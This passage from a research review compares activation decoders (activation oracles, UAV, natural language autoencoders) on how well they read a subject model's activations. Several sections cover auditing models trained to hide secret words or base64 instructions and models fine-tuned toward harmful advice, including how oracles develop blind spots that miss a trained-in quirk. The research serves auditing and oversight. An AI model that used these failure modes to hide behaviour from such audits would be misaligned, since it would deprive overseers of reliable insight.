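The measure chrF counts shared sequences of characters. In the study's scores, shown here, Qwen3-8B did better than Qwen3-4B on three of the four measures of the answers and was 0.001 lower on the other, so accuracy rose fairly steadily with size. The study's text contradicts these scores. According to the text, Qwen3-8B did worse on every measure, which would mean that a larger decoder doesn't always help.

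Qwen3-8B is also the closest to Llama in size, and the two scored almost the same. Llama was ahead by 0.003 on ROUGE-L and 0.011 on BERTScore. Qwen3-14B beat Llama by about 0.01 on both, which is about as large as Llama's lead over Qwen3-4B. The study gives no confidence interval for Qwen3-14B's lead, so it may be real but is not well established.

The Qwen decoders may also have had an unfair advantage. A compressed version of Qwen3-14B wrote the questions and reference answers, and ROUGE-L scores are higher when an answer uses the same words as the reference. A decoder from the same family could therefore match the reference wording more often without extracting more from the activation. Training on 950,000 of these answers should have taught Llama the style too, but any remaining mismatch could affect differences as small as 0.01.

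Decoder size helped most on questions about facts. Scores for topic and tone changed little between decoders, possibly because that information is easy to recover once the adapter has converted the vector.

### How much of the score comes from the activation

A decoder can get partial credit without using the activation. Zhao and colleagues tested this by removing parts of the system. The unmodified decoder did poorly without an activation, especially on facts. Adding soft tokens from an untrained adapter did not help, and the adapter from the first stage helped only modestly. They also trained one version on activations paired with the wrong answers.

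The most informative control kept the fine-tuned LoRA but removed the soft tokens, so it had no information about the particular text. It still did much better than the unmodified decoder on questions about topic and tone, because it had learnt what typical answers look like. It did much worse than the complete system on questions about facts and gist.

This affects how to interpret the near-tie between Llama and Qwen. Part of each decoder's score on topic and tone comes from habits that any decoder can learn. The fact questions depend more on the activation, and Llama led by 0.030 on ROUGE-L there instead of 0.012.

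Absolute accuracy was also low. Two language-model judges checked 50 answers to each kind of question against the original texts. The answers apparently came from Qwen3-4B decoding its own activations. The judges rated 64% to 70% of answers to fact questions at least partly right about the topic, but only 24% to 30% at least partly right about the details. For gist questions, the figures were 8% to 16% for the topic and 4% to 6% for the details. So an auditor can't necessarily rely on either decoder, even though the two performed almost equally well.

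Scores based on word overlap can hide such errors. When asked which part of Osaka a place was in, the decoder answered "the Kita-ku district", but the right answer was Nishinari-ku, a different part of the city. That answer still got a ROUGE-L score of 0.33, probably because both names end in "ku".

### The same comparison with a stricter judge

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (September 2026), Zhao, He, Du and new co-authors retrained UAV on new data and scored its answers with a language-model judge, Qwen3-32B, instead of word overlap. The judge compared each answer with the original text and gave it 0 to 4 points, which the researchers rescaled to between 0 and 1. A wrong name or date got 0, even if it was of the right type.

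On Llama's layer-31 activations, UAV scored 0.492 with Llama as the decoder, 0.439 with Qwen3-4B and 0.374 with Qwen3-0.6B. Qwen3-4B was about 11% behind Llama, compared with 4% on ROUGE-L in the earlier study. The data and layer also changed, so the metric may not explain all of the difference. But on gist questions, Llama was ahead in the judge's scores (0.454 against 0.397), whereas Qwen had been slightly ahead on ROUGE-L.

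Another experiment in the study gives a reason to distrust BERTScore. The researchers trained a decoder to write text from which another model could correctly answer gist questions. The decoder's gist score rose from 0.254 to 0.363, but its BERTScore fell from 0.424 to 0.348. When they rewarded BERTScore instead, the scores for gist and detail both fell slightly. A small difference in BERTScore between two decoders is therefore weak evidence about which one recovers more information.

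### When the outside decoder overtakes the subject

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* also introduces AVPO, a method with which an outside decoder outperforms the subject. The decoder reconstructs the original text from the activation without seeing the question, and Qwen3-32B then answers the question from the reconstruction alone.

The decoder first trains on the original texts. It then goes through several rounds of preference training. In each round, it writes eight reconstructions per activation, and the researchers score them with

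R = 0.35G + 0.35D + 0.30A

G is the score for the gist question, D is the score for a question about a detail, and A measures how well the names and numbers match the original. Training makes the decoder more likely to produce the best of the eight and less likely to produce the worst. The table gives the average of the gist and detail scores.

| Subject | Stage of training | Subject decodes itself | Qwen3-4B decodes |
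|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reconstruction only | 0.458 | 0.389 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | One preference round | 0.511 | 0.472 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Best round | 0.608 | 0.624 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Reconstruction only | 0.473 | 0.411 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | One preference round | 0.523 | 0.503 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Best round | 0.587 | 0.638 |

The subject was clearly ahead at first, but its lead shrank after one round and then disappeared. With the 24-billion-parameter Mistral as the subject, even Qwen3-0.6B reached 0.520 after five rounds. This is slightly higher than the scores of LatentQA (0.516) and an activation oracle (0.496) when Mistral decoded itself.

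These results show that a same-model decoder's lead can depend on the training method, but they are weaker evidence that Qwen extracts more from the activations than the subject does. Later training rounds made the reconstructions repetitive, especially Mistral's. In Mistral's best round, repeated phrases made up at least half the text in 56% of its reconstructions of its own activations, compared with 30% for Qwen3-4B. Mistral may have done worse than Qwen because its text degenerated during training. With Llama as the subject, repetition was more common for Qwen3-4B (37%) than for Llama (28%), but Qwen's lead was small and came entirely from gist questions.

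The scoring may also favour Qwen. Qwen3-32B answered the questions from the reconstructions and graded the answers, both during preference training and in the final test. All the decoders were trained towards the same measure, but a Qwen decoder may write reconstructions that are easier for another Qwen model to use. Qwen3-32B ranked answers much as GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.3-70B did, with correlations of about 0.88, but that comparison tests only its grading, not how it answers from the reconstructions.

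In one comparison without a Qwen decoder, Mistral-Small-24B, which is three times Llama's size and from an unrelated family, decoded Llama's layer-31 activations. It outscored Llama on both gist and detail, before preference training and after one round. This is the clearest result in which a larger outside decoder beats the subject.

Size does not seem to explain all of the difference. With reconstruction training only, the score rose from 0.348 for Qwen3-0.6B to 0.389 for Qwen3-4B, or about 0.015 for each doubling in size. Llama, the subject, is twice the size of Qwen3-4B and scored 0.069 higher. This suggests that the subject had an advantage beyond its size, although three models from two families are not enough to establish a trend. The study did not include Qwen3-8B, which is closer to Llama in size and would have made this comparison much easier.

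### Why Ministral failed where Qwen succeeded

The missing adapter is an obvious explanation for Ministral's failure. UAV had 241 million parameters for converting the vectors, while Ministral had to learn the conversion through LoRA in its own layers. Beyond a certain point, adapter size seems to matter little. When Zhao and colleagues paired Llama with Qwen3-4B, they tried adapters with about 100 million to just over a billion parameters, and the largest had the lowest BERTScore. Enlarging the decoder's LoRA helped more. However, even their smallest adapter was about ten times the size of an affine map, so we don't know whether an affine map would have been enough. Meng and colleagues' affine adapter worked fairly well on SAE features, but only within the Gemma family.

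UAV also had much more training data. All of Ministral's training questions came from Pan and colleagues' instruction prompts, which supplied only about 7% of UAV's. A shortage of data should hurt an outside decoder more than the subject, as it did in Li, Guo and colleagues' study. UAV also got further training on the subject's vectors in the reconstruction stage. Removing that stage lowered UAV's scores, but UAV still worked.

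The kind of training question probably matters as much as the amount of training data. Zhao and colleagues trained one version of UAV without any fact questions, and it got a BERTScore of 0.143 on facts. A version trained on all the kinds of question together scored 0.361. Like the first version, Ministral trained without fact questions. Its training questions were about an assistant's behaviour, and its test questions were about currencies and constellations.

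But Llama's own decoder had the same training as Ministral and still averaged 0.61 at layer 15. Ministral may have done worse for the same reason that Qwen3-8B did worse on full activations than on SAE features in Li, Guo and colleagues' study. An outside decoder relies on a learnt conversion, which may not preserve information that its training questions didn't cover.

The scoring made the conflict look larger. Ministral got no credit for an answer in the right general area, while overlap scores give some credit to wrong answers and even to learnt habits. UAV's decoders also worked from a single vector, whereas LIT used one for every token. UAV's scores were low for every decoder, which leaves less room for differences between them. Still, scoring can't be the main reason for the conflict, because the gap between Qwen3-4B and Llama stayed modest with the stricter judge.

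Neither of the studies with successful outside decoders tested them on material unlike their training data. UAV's test texts were new but came from the same sources as its training texts. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* includes such tests, on harmful requests and clinical notes, but only with Llama decoding itself. To tell the explanations apart, researchers could train UAV on Pan and colleagues' questions alone and then test it on the six fact tasks.

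### Activation oracles across families

None of these studies tested an activation oracle built from a different model family than the subject. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* compares AVPO with oracles and LatentQA decoders for both of its subjects, but in every case the subject decodes its own activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) also describes the oracle as a LoRA-tuned copy of the subject.

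Karvonen and colleagues designed oracles to accept single activations, long sequences and vectors from different sources, but the method has no adapter, so it can't pass Llama's vectors to the narrower Qwen3-4B. Even if the widths matched, the decoder would have to learn to convert the vectors during fine-tuning, as Ministral did, although an oracle's broader training might help. An oracle with a UAV-style adapter, trained on context prediction, would be more promising, since UAV's first stage is a similar task.

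## What happens to accuracy when the decoder and the subject are differently fine-tuned copies of one model?

The main tests of activation oracles pair an oracle with a subject from the same model family, but the two often have different weights. An auditor of a fine-tuned model may already have an oracle for the original model and prefer not to train another. That oracle usually still works if the fine-tuning was light. Training a new oracle on the fine-tuned model can make the oracle miss the behaviour the auditor is looking for.

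### An oracle for the original model

Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on an original chat model and then applied it unchanged to fine-tuned copies. During training on the open models, they turned the oracle's LoRA off to collect activations and on to answer questions about them, so the subject and decoder shared the original weights.

In the secret-word tests, the oracle and the subject are each the original model plus a LoRA. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, point out that the two models differ only in these small additions. The oracle has to decode activations that the subject's LoRA has changed.

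The decoder and the subject are still usually differently fine-tuned copies of one model. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* also uses this setup. It gives the decoder the options "evaluation" and "deployment" in both orders and averages the results, because a decoder may favour the option it read last.

### Secret words and hidden instructions

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models trained to keep secrets. One test, Taboo, uses the twenty Gemma models that hint at a secret word. In another, a version of Llama-3.3-70B follows instructions written in base64, an encoding that turns text into an unreadable string, and does not reveal them. The researchers told the subject to reveal its secret, received a harmless reply, and then asked the oracle about the subject's activations.

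The oracle named the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. For the hidden instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, though, the oracle did worse than a simpler method that doesn't use activations and instead lets the subject complete a user message beginning with words like "The secret is".

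These results compare methods and include no decoder from another model family, so they can't show whether a fine-tuned copy decodes better than an outside model. The white-box methods in the comparison were mostly versions of the logit lens, which doesn't use a trained decoder.

The 21% also understates how much the oracle can recover. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech asked four oracles 6,000 questions each. They scored the free-form answers and also measured which of the twenty possible words each oracle gave the highest probability.

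| Original model | Free answer correct (%) | Best of 20 listed words correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.7 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.4 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4 | 64.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43.3 | 55.0 |

Without activations, the oracle's input would be the same for every word, so no method could score above 5%. Nearly all the wrong free answers named none of the twenty words. The oracle often wrote "secret" or "password", and the Qwen3.6 oracle wrote nothing 14% of the time. In these failed cases, scoring the listed words still found the right one a third to a half of the time. Much of the error therefore comes from how the oracle answers, and less from a mismatch between the two copies. But an auditor who doesn't know what a model is hiding has no such list, so the lower free-answer scores are closer to what an audit would achieve.

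### Auditing misaligned copies

Karvonen and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B-IT to give bad medical advice, give risky financial advice or encourage dangerous sports. They mixed in ordinary chat data so that the training would not leave an unusually obvious trace. They then gave the subject and the original model the same harmless request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. For each of the first ten tokens, the researchers subtracted the original model's activation from the subject's, and the oracle described the difference. An agent built on GPT-5 read the ten descriptions and guessed what the fine-tuning had taught the subject.

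The guesses scored about 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. The Activation Difference Lens, an earlier method that combines Patchscopes with steering, scored about the same, and methods without access to activations scored slightly lower. A score of 2 means that the agent identified the topic, such as finance, but did not recognize that the advice was harmful. There may have been little more to find, since only one of the six subjects often gave misaligned answers on other topics.

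The oracle had never been trained on differences between activations, so this was a harder test of transfer than the secret words. But computing those differences requires subtracting the original model's activations, and an auditor may not have a copy of that model.

### Natural language autoencoders

None of these tests shows how much the subject's fine-tuning reduces accuracy, because the original model has no secret to find. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Kit Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2026, allow a comparison before and after fine-tuning because researchers can score them on any activation.

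An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the subject. The decoder, which the papers call the verbalizer, writes a short description of an activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training was unstable when both began as exact copies, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), so they first learn from activations paired with Claude's summaries of the preceding text.

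After that, the two models train together. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), for example, the decoder writes eight descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning favours those that lead to the best reconstructions. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, give the reward as

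r = −2(1 − cos(h, ĥ))

Here h is the activation, ĥ is the reconstruction and cos is their cosine similarity. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and one at right angles to the original scores −2. The decoder doesn't answer questions, so an auditor has to look for relevant information in its descriptions.

Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, applied the four publicly released NLAs, without training them further, to Taboo models. They used three subjects for each original model, one hiding the word "moon", one "ship" and one "snow", and decoded the activation at every token position.

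| Original model | Hidden word named, all positions (%) | Hidden word named, identical text (%) | Another subject's word named, identical text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.8 | 12.2 | 2.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.8 | 22.2 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26.8 | 25.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14.3 | 13.5 | 0.3 |

The figures of 14% to 27% are averages over three subjects. For individual subjects, the share ranged from 10% for Llama with "ship" to 34% for Gemma-3-27B with "snow".

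The two right-hand columns cover only positions where all three subjects had processed identical text. At one such position in a question about the secret word, the Gemma-3-12B decoder's output was about moon trivia for one subject, word associations for "ship" for another, and snow and ice vocabulary for the third. The text and the decoder were the same each time, so the difference must have come from how fine-tuning had changed the activations. This is good evidence that a decoder for the original model can detect a change in the subject's weights.

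These shares are not comparable with the oracles' accuracy, because an auditor can read descriptions from many positions and needs the word to appear in only one of them, but must then recognise it among many irrelevant words.

### How far apart can the copies be?

Blasi Núñez and colleagues measured the cost of fine-tuning more directly, with the same four NLAs and twenty Taboo models for each. They compared how well the NLA reconstructed activations from the subject and from the original model. Their measure is the fraction of variance explained:

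FVE = 1 − (average reconstruction error) / σ²

Here σ² is the variance of the original model's activations on neutral prompts. The distance that fine-tuning moved each activation was also measured in the same units, so a shift of 1 is about as large as the usual spread between neutral prompts.

| Original model | Median shift, Taboo prompts | Median shift, neutral prompts | Change in FVE, Taboo prompts | Change in FVE, neutral prompts |
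|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.09 | +0.10 | +0.09 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.26 | 0.10 | −0.02 | +0.05 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.52 | 0.10 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.72 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −0.08 |

Reconstruction became clearly worse only for Llama, the largest model. Its activations had shifted the most, and its NLA also lost more accuracy than the others for a shift of the same size. But this NLA had been much more accurate to begin with, so it still reconstructed the Llama subjects about as well as the smallest NLA reconstructed the original Qwen. Llama is the only model of its family in the test, so we can't tell whether its size is the reason for the larger drop.

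The gains for Qwen are harder to explain. Fine-tuning could have made the activations more alike, and therefore easier to reconstruct. Measured accuracy would then rise even if the decoder understood the fine-tuned copies no better than the original, because σ² in the formula always comes from the original model.

A low score is ambiguous too, because the reconstructor has only learnt to produce the original model's activations. If the decoder correctly describes an activation that fine-tuning has moved, the reconstructor may still return the vector that the original model would have had, which would lower the score. This may partly explain why the Llama decoder could still name hidden words.

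A decoder can fail on a copy of its model that has had heavy further training. Blasi Núñez and colleagues also tried the Qwen2.5-7B NLA on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, which shares its base model but had further pretraining on more than 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code, and its own instruction tuning. The reconstructions were too poor for the NLA to be usable. But reconstruction quality did not drop significantly on a version of Qwen2.5-7B lightly trained for a more human-like conversational tone, or on three versions trained on bad advice.

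Shared ancestry is therefore not enough for accurate decoding. Llama-3-8B decoded features from Llama-3.1-8B almost as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself did, but Li, Guo and colleagues had trained it on those features. The NLA had no training on Qwen2.5-Coder's activations. Brief retraining or a simple adapter might have restored much of its accuracy, but the study didn't include either.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues also compared kinds of decoder on the three versions trained on bad advice. They used the same sort of audit as Karvonen and colleagues, with an activation oracle they trained for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The Activation Difference Lens averaged 3.55 out of 5, the oracle 3.18 and the NLA 2.67, while an agent that could only talk to the models averaged 1.80. The NLA's descriptions usually opened with the genre and format of a text, and the agent reading them often took this for the main finding.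 So two decoders that both began as copies of the original model can still score differently because of what they learnt to write.

### Oracles built from a model that already has the quirk

All these decoders learnt from an original model that lacked the behaviour under investigation. In a LessWrong post, Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues argue that auditors can't always have such a model. Some behaviours emerge during pretraining or build up over several stages of training, so there may be no earlier version without them.

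Researchers tested this with differently fine-tuned copies of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model. Seven copies had a preference for Italian food and seven had a fixation on military submarines, with each copy in a group trained by a different method. The researchers built one oracle (decoder) from an Italian-food copy, one from a submarine copy and one from a model with neither quirk. They then gave every oracle activations from both groups, collected on prompts unrelated to the quirks.

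The Italian-food oracle detected the preference for Italian food less often than the other two oracles, whichever method had produced the subject, but it detected the submarine fixation about as well as the oracle from the unaltered model. The submarine oracle showed the reverse pattern. Subtracting the activations of the oracle's own starting model from the subject's did not solve the problem.

Fornasiere and colleagues also repeated the Taboo test on Gemma-2-9B-IT, this time with an oracle built from each Taboo model. Each oracle matched its subject as closely as a trained decoder can, but was much worse at naming its own model's hidden word than the oracle built from plain Gemma. Oracles built from other Taboo models also tended to score below the plain Gemma oracle.

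A possible explanation for the Taboo result is that the oracle inherited the subject's training not to output the hidden word. An oracle built from a model that hides "moon" starts with weights trained not to write "moon". To rule this out, an experiment must vary the activations the oracle trains on while keeping its starting weights fixed.

### The same starting weights with different training activations

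*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, a July 2026 study, tests this case. Its oracles are all LoRAs on the original Qwen3-8B, trained on the same questions and answers. They differ only in which model supplies the activations, which is either the original or a Taboo model that hides the word "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book".

The effect was clearest for subjects that willingly gave hints and whose fine-tuning included no ordinary chat data:

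| Source of the oracle's training activations | Hidden word named (%) | Hidden word or a close associate named (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 94 | 99 |
| Taboo models with other words | 71 | 86 |
| Taboo model with the same word | 35 | 51 |

These scores are much higher than those in the earlier Taboo tests, probably because the oracle received activations from the subject's replies. If a reply contains a good hint, the oracle may guess the word from the hint. The study describes the scores as averages over several kinds of prompt, including unrelated ones. But the averages may leave out the harder prompts, because the oracle for the original model scored only 93% on requests for a hint, the easiest kind. With subjects trained to refuse, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

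Another test used one subject that was hiding both "leaf" and "moon". When the subject gave hints, the oracle for the original model assigned an average probability of 0.060 to "leaf" and 0.320 to "moon". The oracle trained on the leaf model assigned 0.011 and 0.239, and the oracle trained on the moon model assigned 0.069 and 0.143. Compared with the original model's oracle, each of these two did proportionally worse on the word from its own training than on the other word. All three oracles received activations from the same subject, so this weakness must come from the oracle.

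An auditor could not have noticed the problem from the oracle's confidence. On hints about "leaf", the oracle trained on the leaf model gave its top answer a probability of 0.86 and "leaf" only 0.28. The oracle for the original model gave its top answer a slightly lower probability, 0.80, but gave "leaf" 0.63.

### How an oracle learns to ignore a concept

Fornasiere and colleagues propose a simple explanation. Roughly speaking, an activation on prompt x is the sum of a part that is always there and a part that depends on the prompt:

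h(x) = m + d(x)

The oracle's training questions ask about the content of the prompt, so the right answers depend on d(x) and never on m. Mentioning m always makes an answer worse, and the oracle learns to disregard it. In a model that is obsessed with Italian food, the activations contain an additional part q:

h(x) = m + q(x) + d(x)

This part may be stronger on prompts about food, but it is present throughout training and no answer refers to it, so the oracle learns to ignore q along with m. An oracle trained on the original model is never exposed to q, so it treats Italian food as part of the content when it receives the altered model's activations.

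Fornasiere and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a precise account, but it fits the results well. It predicts a blind spot for one concept and little change for others, and that this blind spot will appear even if the oracle starts from the original weights, as it did in the July study. Diluting the altered model's training with ordinary chat data should weaken q, and in the two-word test dilution did reduce the damage. The leaf oracle gave "leaf" a probability of 0.043 with dilution and 0.011 without.

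The July study also looked for the blind spot inside the oracle. Probes could still identify the hidden word from the oracle's own activations, with over 90% accuracy when the subject gave hints (chance is 20%). The study concludes that the information reaches the oracle but not its answer. However, the probes used activations averaged over the tokens of the oracle's answer. If an oracle consistently wrote "tree" when the word was "leaf", a probe could identify the subject from that wrong answer.

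Removing parts of the oracle's LoRA gives stronger evidence. When the researchers removed it from layers 18 to 23 of 36, the probability of the hidden word rose to between 1.5 and 3 times its previous level for all five oracles. The original weights in those layers evidently passed on information that the fine-tuned weights suppressed. The test used only 20 activation samples per word. In some cases the probability stayed below what a good oracle achieves, so other layers may contribute too.

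Training a decoder on altered models doesn't have to make it miss what fine-tuning added. Blasi Núñez and colleagues continued training an NLA decoder for Qwen2.5-7B on word analogies and on activation differences between six Taboo models and the original, with an extra reward for naming the hidden word. On seven Taboo models with different hidden words, the share of descriptions that named the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%. For Gemma-3-12B, it rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%. The correct answers here depended on what fine-tuning had added, so training rewarded the decoder for using it.

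### Can closeness of weights hurt?

In the July study, the blind spot came from training an oracle on activations that always contained a concept and answers that never mentioned it. The oracles with and without the blind spot started from identical weights, so the results don't show that similar weights are harmful in themselves. But an auditor who builds an oracle from the altered model in the usual way gets both the closer weights and the harmful training data. The decoder closest to the subject can then be the worst one for that behaviour, even if it decodes the subject's other activations well.

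Large differences in weights can also reduce accuracy, as they did with Qwen2.5-Coder. The best starting point for the oracle is probably a version of the subject from shortly before the behaviour appeared, because it is close enough to share the subject's coordinates but has not learnt to treat the behaviour as background. No study has compared oracles from a series of checkpoints to find how close that version should be. Both studies of blind spots used subjects with a strong, deliberately trained quirk, which Fornasiere and colleagues call the worst case. A behaviour that appears only in rare situations would be absent from most of the training activations, so the oracle would have less chance to learn to ignore it.

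A decoder from another model family may have the same problem. Universal Activation Verbalizer, for instance, trains its adapter on the subject's activations, with answers about the text the subject has read. If the subject already had a quirk, the adapter could learn to discard it, as an oracle does. Comparing an adapter trained on a Taboo model with one trained on the original model would show whether using a decoder from another family helps prevent this.

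## Does the decoder read the activation, or rely on what the two models already share?

A decoder can give a correct answer without using the activation. It may already have the answer, or it may recover only the text the subject was processing and answer from that. Researchers have checked this by withholding the activation, by giving a model the text instead, and by asking about facts that appear only in the subject's weights. Much of the accuracy of same-model decoders, and much of their lead over other models, does not depend on the inserted activation. Decoders with broader training extract some information that the text doesn't state, but usually not much.

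### Predicting the effect of a replaced activation

Li, Guo and colleagues trained decoders for two tasks besides describing features. In the first, the subject processes a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of", followed by a short list of possible answers. The researchers replace its activations at one token, across a quarter of its layers, with a vector from a similar prompt about Rome. The decoder receives the original text, the replacement vector, and the token and layers where the vector is inserted. It must predict whether the subject's answer will change and what the answer will be.

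| Subject | Decoder | Vector supplied | Exact match (%) | Change predicted (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Yes | 64.0 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | No | 59.9 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 54.1 | 73.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 48.6 | 77.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | No | 45.2 | 73.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Yes | 41.7 | 75.1 |

An exact match requires both parts of the prediction to be right. The F1 score evaluates only the prediction of whether the answer changes, and it gives both outcomes equal weight.

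Each model predicted its own answers better than the other model did. But when predicting Qwen's answers, Qwen without the vector was still 5.8 points ahead of Llama with it, which is 59% of the original 9.9-point gap. When predicting Llama's answers, Llama without the vector was still 3.5 points ahead of Qwen with it, or 51% of the original 6.9-point gap.

These percentages are probably underestimates, because the researchers withheld the vector only from the subject's own decoder. The vector's contribution to the gap is

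(S₁ − S₀) − (O₁ − O₀)

where S is the score of the subject's own decoder, O is the outside decoder's score, and 1 and 0 mean with and without the vector. For Qwen, S₁ − S₀ is 4.1 points, but nobody measured O₀. If Llama made no use of the vector, the vector accounts for 4.1 of the 9.9 points. If Llama also gained 4.1 points from it, the vector accounts for none of the gap. It could account for more than 4.1 points only if it made Llama's predictions worse.

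A decoder can guess much of the yes-or-no part from the position of the replacement. When Llama was the subject, replacing the last token of the city's name in the first eight layers changed the answer in 449 of 478 test cases. Replacing a word such as "capital" in the last eight layers changed it in 22 of 370. Using only distinctions that the text reveals, a rule that always predicts the more common outcome in the training data for that kind of token and those layers would get an F1 of about 74, based on the study's published counts. Llama got 73.9 without the vector. Li, Guo and colleagues balanced the data to limit such shortcuts, but evidently some remained.

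The rule can't supply the answer, but having the subject's weights helps. A copy of Qwen can work out what Qwen would answer, even when Qwen is wrong, by processing the prompt itself. In doing so it also recomputes something close to the subject's original activations, so withholding the vector removes only the replacement activation. This advantage of being the same model comes from simulating the subject and doesn't require decoding an inserted vector.

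### Predicting the effect of a removed hint

In the second task, the decoder receives no activation. The subject answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a hint, such as "The answer is B". The decoder sees the same text and predicts whether the subject's answer would change without the hint, and if so, to what.

With Qwen as the subject, Qwen scored 83.4% on exact match and Llama 58.1%. With Llama as the subject, Llama scored 63.8% and Qwen 56.7%. The 25-point gap for Qwen is more than twice its gap on replaced activations, even though there was no vector to decode. Llama's hints were worded differently (they gave the answer to "the previous, unrelated question"), which may partly explain the difference between the two subjects.

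Simulation is again the most likely explanation. A copy of Qwen can predict what Qwen would answer without the hint by ignoring the hint and answering the question. But it needed training to do this. Untrained Qwen scored 8.9%, and it predicted that the answer would change only 8.6% of the time, although removing the hint changed the answer in about two thirds of the test cases.

Li, Guo and colleagues count both tasks as evidence for privileged access, which is fair under their definition because each model explains itself better than the other model does. But we can learn little from these results about whether shared coordinates help a decoder. The feature-description task is a better test because the decoder receives only a direction and a layer number, so it has no prompt from which to simulate the subject. Qwen's low score on Llama's full activations is therefore stronger evidence that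 shared coordinates help than the gaps on these two tasks are.

### Answering from the text alone

Many standard tests for decoders use questions that any capable model could answer after seeing the subject's text. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues checked this on the six fact tasks where Ministral had done badly as a decoder for Llama. They gave a model the original text and the question but no activations.

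Given only the text, Llama averaged 0.64, the same as the LIT decoder for its activations. Ministral averaged 0.68 from the text, and LIT averaged 0.61 on Ministral's activations. Patchscopes scored 0.38 for Llama and 0.27 for Ministral, even though a correct answer at any layer counted. LIT was significantly better than text-only Llama on two of the six tasks, an athlete's position (0.66 against 0.59) and sport (0.84 against 0.76), and significantly worse on one, the country a food comes from (0.45 against 0.58). The scoring favoured LIT because it counted only the first 20 tokens of an answer, and the text-only models tended to be wordy.

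A test like this can show that an activation has lost information about the input, but not that it contains anything the input lacks. Ministral could answer most of the questions when it saw the text, so its average of 0.08 on Llama's activations measures how badly it recovered the input. We can't tell from this test whether either decoder could detect something that Llama itself had added.

### Reconstructing the text from the activations

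A decoder might answer such questions by text inversion, reconstructing the input and then answering from the reconstruction. To test how well this could work, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained a copy of Llama on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct the original text from Llama's layer-15 activations.

With an activation for every token, the reconstructions were nearly perfect, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures how many word sequences two texts share. An ordinary Llama model that saw only the reconstructions averaged 0.64 on the fact questions, so text inversion is enough to explain LIT's accuracy.

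Reconstructions from one activation were much rougher. The best inverter, the small model T5-Base, scored 13 on BLEU. Given an activation from "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005", it wrote "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". It recovered the structure and the date but replaced one football ground with another. Even so, Llama averaged about 0.31 on the fact questions when it answered from these reconstructions, while Patchscopes averaged about 0.10 with one activation from the same layer and one attempt.

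Text inversion uses the activation, so it isn't guessing. An outside decoder can do it only after learning to convert the subject model's vectors into a form it can use. But once a decoder has recovered the text, any model with the relevant general knowledge can work out the rest of the answer from it.

This changes how to interpret the near-ties between Llama and Qwen in *Universal Activation Verbalizer*. Controls without activations showed that its decoders did use the activations. But the decoders learn first to reconstruct the text and then to answer questions about it, and in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* a second model answers from the reconstruction alone. Both studies therefore show that an outside decoder can recover the subject's input about as well as the subject can, but not that it can recover what the subject concluded from that input.

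### Facts that only the subject has learnt

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues built the PersonaQA dataset to test whether a decoder can supply knowledge that is absent from the subject model's input text. They fine-tuned a subject model on biographies of 72 fictional people, each with a country and five favourites, such as a food and a sport. The subject then processed only "My name is" and a person's name, and the decoder had to supply the facts about that person.

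The dataset has three versions. In the first, the facts fit the person's name. For example, Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. The second shuffles the facts among the people. In the third, everything is invented. For example, Thexyx Wyryx comes from Lumina and plays Prismcourt. The decoders were not trained on any of these people. The table gives average accuracy over the six attributes with Llama as both subject and decoder.

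| Facts taught to the subject | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suited to the name | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Invented | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LIT looked fairly accurate when the facts matched the names, but for the subject that had learnt shuffled facts, it gave the correct country only 3% of the time. When the same answers were scored against the original, unshuffled facts, accuracy on the country rose to 94%. The decoder had evidently recovered the name and then given the country that the name suggests, rather than the one the subject had learnt.

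This is strong evidence against taking such answers as reports of the subject's beliefs. The zeros in the last row are harder to interpret. The subject had learnt the invented facts reasonably well, completing 50% to 92% of sentences about them correctly, depending on the attribute. But a model may retrieve someone's favourite drink only when the prompt calls for it, in which case the activations from "My name is Thexyx Wyryx" would not contain that information. The decoder also had no basis for associating any vector with a made-up word like "Prismcourt", so it could be sensitive to the activation and still be unable to name what it represents.

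### Teaching the decoder the same facts

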